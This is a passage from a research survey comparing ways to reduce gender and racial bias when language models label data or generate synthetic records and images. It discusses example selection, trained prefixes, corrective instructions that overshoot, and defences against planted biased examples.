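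The correction also carried over to test occupations that did not appear in the examples. Bias was 26.5% with 100 stereotyped examples and 16.8% with 100 anti-stereotyped ones. With 20 to 80 examples, the difference was only about 2 to 4 points, so the larger difference at 100 may be partly due to the particular examples used.

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, varied the gender mix of the examples given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which predicted whether people in the Adult data had a high income. Without examples, the gap between women and men in the rate of high-income predictions was 0.223. It fell to 0.169 with equal numbers of women and men in the examples, and to 0.158 when all the examples were women, so most of the improvement came from having examples at all. Based on the published rates, the test set appears to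 have been balanced by gender and income, which tends to make the gaps on Adult look smaller.

A second test isolated the effect of gender by changing only the gender stated in the example records. Changing women to men raised the gap from 0.145 to 0.227, and changing men to women lowered it from 0.203 to 0.168. The two changes moved the gap in opposite directions, as symmetry predicts, but the first had more than twice the effect of the second. Both results come from a single random draw of examples.

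Hu, Liu and Du also tested relabelling the outcomes. They took examples of women, half with high incomes and half with low ones, and labelled them all as high earners in one version and low earners in the other. Both versions reduced the share of women in the test whom the model predicted to have high incomes, from 36% to 32% in one and 18% in the other, and widened the gap between women and men. The high-income labels should have raised that share. One possible reason for these results is that the new labels contradicted the other details in the records. Whether the examples were of women or men, relabelling lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points.

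### Searching for better examples

Examples of the same type can have different effects, so some methods search for sets that work well. Hu, Liu and Du group similar training records into clusters, try out sets of examples drawn from them, and give higher scores to records that appear in accurate and fair sets, which makes those records more likely to appear in the next round. With eight examples of women, this search reduced the gap on Adult to 0.066, from 0.152 for a random selection of the same type, and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%.

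Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, choose a new set of examples for each batch of 20 people:

1. For each person, the method finds the 15 most similar training records with the same gender.
2. It sets aside the most similar record as a stand-in for that person, because its true label is known.
3. The next most similar record becomes that person's first example. The method tests each person's examples separately on all 20 stand-ins.
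4. It then combines everyone's examples in one prompt and tests that too. The person whose examples produced the most error gets one more, and the process repeats for ten rounds.
5. The combination with the lowest error becomes the prompt for the real batch.

The error gives equal weight to the share of wrong predictions and the gap between women and men in positive predictions. These are averages over four models and two datasets, Adult and Compas:

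| Examples | Gap between women and men | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 65.4% |
| Random | 0.233 | 67.7% |
| Most similar record for each person | 0.206 | 69.3% |
| SMITE | 0.172 | 69.8% |

The method reduced the gap by about a quarter compared with random examples, without losing accuracy. The paper's most striking result, a total error of 0.148 for Llama on Adult, seems to be a misprint, since the paper's formula gives 0.195. The search takes a lot of computation, with 210 trial prompts for each batch if every set is tested in every round.

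Both methods select whichever examples produce accurate and even predictions, rather than simply reversing a stereotype, so their success doesn't show that a bias and its correction are symmetrical. Chhikara and colleagues cite earlier work in which flipping the labels of examples reduced bias significantly, so the poor results with relabelled incomes may not hold for other models or ways of flipping labels.

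### Training a prefix

Guo and colleagues correct emotion labels by adding a few trained virtual tokens to the prompt, in front of the text. A virtual token is a list of numbers that the model processes like the numbers for a word, though it doesn't correspond to any word. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

For each of 400 training sentences, the model produces a representation *z*, a list of numbers that summarises the sentence. The training then tries to reduce this loss:

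$$L_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} -\log\frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in A(i)}\exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

*N* is the number of sentences, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar sentences from dissimilar ones. *P(i)* contains the sentences with the same emotion as sentence *i* but the other gender, and *A(i)* those with the same gender but a different emotion. If sentence *i* describes a sad man, the loss falls when its representation moves closer to those of sad women and further from those of happy, angry or frightened men, which makes gender less useful as a clue to emotion.

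The full training loss is a weighted sum of this loss and an ordinary accuracy loss, which rewards correct labels. Guo and colleagues also trained GPT-J with each loss alone. The table shows the effect on MaxTG, the largest gap in recall.

| Prefix | Accuracy | Average MaxTG | Highest MaxTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.295 |
| Accuracy loss only | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.292 |
| Bias loss only | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.196 |
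| Both | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.221 |

The bias loss alone seems to have nearly eliminated the average gap, but it ruined the model as a classifier. With four equally common emotions, a model that labeled every sentence "joy" would have an accuracy of 0.25 and no gap. The combined version is more useful because it lowered the highest gap by a quarter and kept accuracy at 0.84, though its average gap was no better than with the accuracy loss alone.

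Simpler corrections did about as well on average. For OPT-6.7B, random examples gave an average MaxTG of 0.18. Balancing the genders in the examples lowered it to 0.17, and counterfactual examples, which typically repeat a sentence with the gender changed, lowered it to 0.15. The trained prefix with random examples also gave 0.15. Accuracy was 0.81 with random examples alone and slightly lower with each correction. The best combination, the prefix with relevant and varied examples, gave 0.12, but those examples gave 0.14 without the prefix.

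### Instructions that overshoot

Sivakumar and colleagues tried a blunter correction in their pronoun task. Before each question, they added a false statement about its two occupations, for instance that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. A milder version used "most" instead of "all". The table shows selection bias in per cent and, in brackets, its correlation across occupations with the model's original bias.

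| Model | No correction | "All" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79 (0.98) | 18.05 (−0.62) | 9.33 (−0.47) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88 (0.94) | 28.96 (−0.80) | 18.12 (−0.74) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23 (0.97) | 15.48 (0.87) | 12.27 (0.58) |

Both versions lowered Llama 3 8B's bias score, but the negative correlations show that they largely reversed the bias. Occupations that the model had associated with men now tended to be associated with women, and vice versa. Since the score ignores direction, a bias of 18% in the new direction looks like an improvement on 28% in the old one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the statement with "all" almost tripled the bias, mostly in the opposite direction. If the bias had reversed for every occupation, the model would have moved by nearly 39 points, four times the distance from its original bias to zero.

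This overshoot also led to mistakes. On sentences where grammar determines the answer, the "all" statement doubled Llama 3 8B's bias, from 7.3% to 15.0%. The model's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98.4% to 80.5%, presumably because it sometimes followed the statement instead of the grammar. The "most" version instead lowered this model's bias to 3.3% and raised its average accuracy slightly, to 96.0%.

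The content of the statements caused these changes, since harmless statements such as "all people are alive" left Llama 3 8B's bias at 28.9%. The same wording affected each model differently. Falcon 40B's bias shrank without reversing. Mistral 7B's bias also reversed, but the size of the change is unclear because its published zero-shot results are identical to Llama 3 8B's, probably by mistake.

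Counter-stereotyped examples can also overshoot, as they did when Sivakumar and colleagues concentrated them on the most biased occupations.

General appeals to fairness did very little to reduce bias. The best instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered Llama 3 8B's bias from 27.8% to 25.8%. Asking the model to explain possible stereotypes or reconsider its answer raised bias slightly, to between 28.5% and 29.6%. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised it to 34.4%, even though the paper describes this method as fairer than the other prompts.

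A more successful method first replaced the occupations with neutral placeholders to hide the stereotype, then restored the original words in a later prompt. This lowered bias to 5.7% in Llama 3 8B and 6.0% in the 70B model without reversing it. But accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3% in the 8B model and from 92.8% to 77.1% in Falcon.

A weaker correlation with the original bias doesn't always mean the model has improved. On BBQ questions about sexual orientation, giving Llama 3 8B a role and asking it to reflect on its answer reduced the correlation from 0.47 to 0.02, but accuracy also fell from 92% to 54%. The correlation may have fallen only because the model was getting so many answers wrong.

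### Defences for generated records

Recasens and colleagues tested ways to reduce bias in synthetic records. They planted fake records in 30% of the 80 examples, as in their experiment with a dishonest contributor.

One defence removes examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal brings the groups' outcome rates closest together. It stops when the rates differ by at most 0.02. Another leaves the examples unchanged and adds an instruction to write equal numbers of positive outcomes for the groups.

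In each cell below, the first figure is the gap in the generated records. The second is the gap in predictions about real people made by a random forest trained on those records. Positive figures mean the targeted group has the planted outcome more often.

| Model and data | No defence | Balanced examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B, Adult | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
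| Mixtral-8x7B, Adult | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.20 |
| Qwen-70B, Adult | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.05 / −0.01 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Granite-8B, Compas | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Compas | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| Qwen-70B, Compas | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.05 |

Balancing the examples reduced both gaps in all six cases. On average, the gap in the records fell from 0.39 to 0.28 and the gap in the predictions from 0.25 to 0.15. But some of the reduction came from having fewer examples in the prompt. Removing the same number at random reduced the gap in the records by about a quarter as much and the gap in the predictions by nearly half as much.

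After balancing, the generated records kept most of their skew, even though the remaining examples had almost no gap. Qwen-70B's Compas records had a gap of 0.61, compared with 0.51 when it was given ordinary real examples. Balancing shortens the prompt, so the model's own tendencies probably have more influence. The remaining fake records can also still affect the output.

The instruction produced the largest correction, cutting Qwen-70B's gap on Compas from 0.72 to 0.06, but the records became almost useless for training. The macro-F1 of the classifier trained on them fell from 0.56 to 0.39. A classifier that made the same prediction for everyone would have no gap between groups and would score about 0.33 if the two outcomes were equally common. On Adult, the same instruction left the gap in Mixtral-8x7B's records unchanged and made the classifier's gap slightly larger.

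Equal outcome rates can also hide a bias that depends on other columns. Suppose half of the people in each group have few previous convictions and half have many, and the records show these rates of reoffending:

| Share who reoffend | Few convictions | Many convictions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The overall rates are equal, so the balancing defence would not change these records. A classifier that picks the more likely outcome would predict reoffending for African Americans with few convictions and for other people with many convictions. If 70% of each group in the real population have few convictions, the classifier would predict reoffending for 70% of African Americans and 30% of everyone else.

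Recasens and colleagues suspect something like this in their results. With Granite-8B's Compas records, the classifier's gap could still grow as they planted more fake examples, even though the defence had equalised the rates in the prompt.

Equal prediction rates don't guarantee equal accuracy. With Qwen-70B's Adult records, balancing the examples nearly closed the gap between groups in the classifier's predictions, but the gap in recall for high earners rose from 0.09 to 0.36.

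### Requests that contradict a stereotype

Image generators provide another test of symmetry, using direct requests instead of examples. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one left a stereotyped attribute open, one asked for the stereotype, and one asked for its opposite. They chose scenes in which the open prompt tended to produce the stereotype, so their results don't describe image prompts in general.

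Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests for a stereotype and 48% of the requests for its opposite. When none of the three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. When all three showed it, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. In this latter group, 31% of the images meant to go against the stereotype showed it anyway. For example, the model kept drawing a man when asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

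These corrections fall short of the request, but they can still change the output substantially. In scenes where the model always drew the stereotype by default, asking for the stereotype could hardly change anything, while asking for the opposite changed more than half of the images.

Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce stereotypes in images generated from the open prompts, and scored the images for bias from 0 to 5. When a language model rewrote the prompts to be less stereotypical, the average score fell from 3.39 to 3.01, but the share of images that still matched the original prompt fell from 87.5% to 76.4%. Naming the stereotype for the language model worked better, lowering the bias score to 2.60 while 80.4% of images still matched. For the mover, the rewritten prompt only added "regardless of gender".

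The method with the lowest bias score, 1.01, altered the numerical representation of the prompt, but only 23% of its images still showed what the prompt described. The score fell mainly because the model was generating something else, so the largest reduction was again one of the least useful.

### Whether corrections are larger in generation

Only one comparison between labels and records is nearly like for like. Chhikara and colleagues and Recasens and colleagues both used Mixtral-8x7B with the Adult and Compas datasets and measured the gap in outcome rates between groups. The table shows this gap before and after each study chose its examples for fairness.

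| Data | Labels | Generated records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.228 → 0.150 (down 34%) | 0.27 → 0.17 (down 37%) |
| Compas | 0.226 → 0.208 (down 8%) | 0.25 → 0.22 (down 12%) |

The reductions are slightly larger for the records, but the differences are too small to support the hypothesis. The label study also looked at women and men, while the record study looked at married American women on Adult and African Americans on Compas. The label study started from random real examples and the record study from examples with planted fakes. The similar results could be a coincidence, but they give no sign that corrections are much stronger in generation.

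The effects of instructions are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the instructions for records and labels were not equally specific. On average, instructions roughly halved the gap in the generated records, whereas the best general instruction barely changed Llama 3 8B's choice of labels. The instruction for the records named the exact quantity that the researchers measured, while the instruction for the labels only discouraged stereotypes. The false statements about occupations were also specific, and they moved labels so far that the bias reversed.

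There is still a plausible reason for corrections to be larger in generated records. A model that invents a person can also invent a high income for her, and no fact about her makes that wrong. A model that labels a real person has a correct answer to find, and each label it changes to narrow a gap may be a mistake. The greater freedom in generation makes a correction easier to carry out, but errors can then appear later, when someone trains a classifier on the records. (Length alone can also make a correction look larger, but it magnifies the original bias in the same way.)

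If generated records respond more strongly to examples than labels do, they will also be easier to overcorrect. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.20 in both its labels and its records, and the examples have a weight of 0.25 for labels and 0.75 for records. By the mixture formula, examples with a gap of −0.60 reduce the gap in the labels to zero. The same examples give the records a gap of −0.40, twice the original bias and in the opposite direction. Anyone who tunes a set of corrective examples on labels should therefore test it again before using it to generate records.
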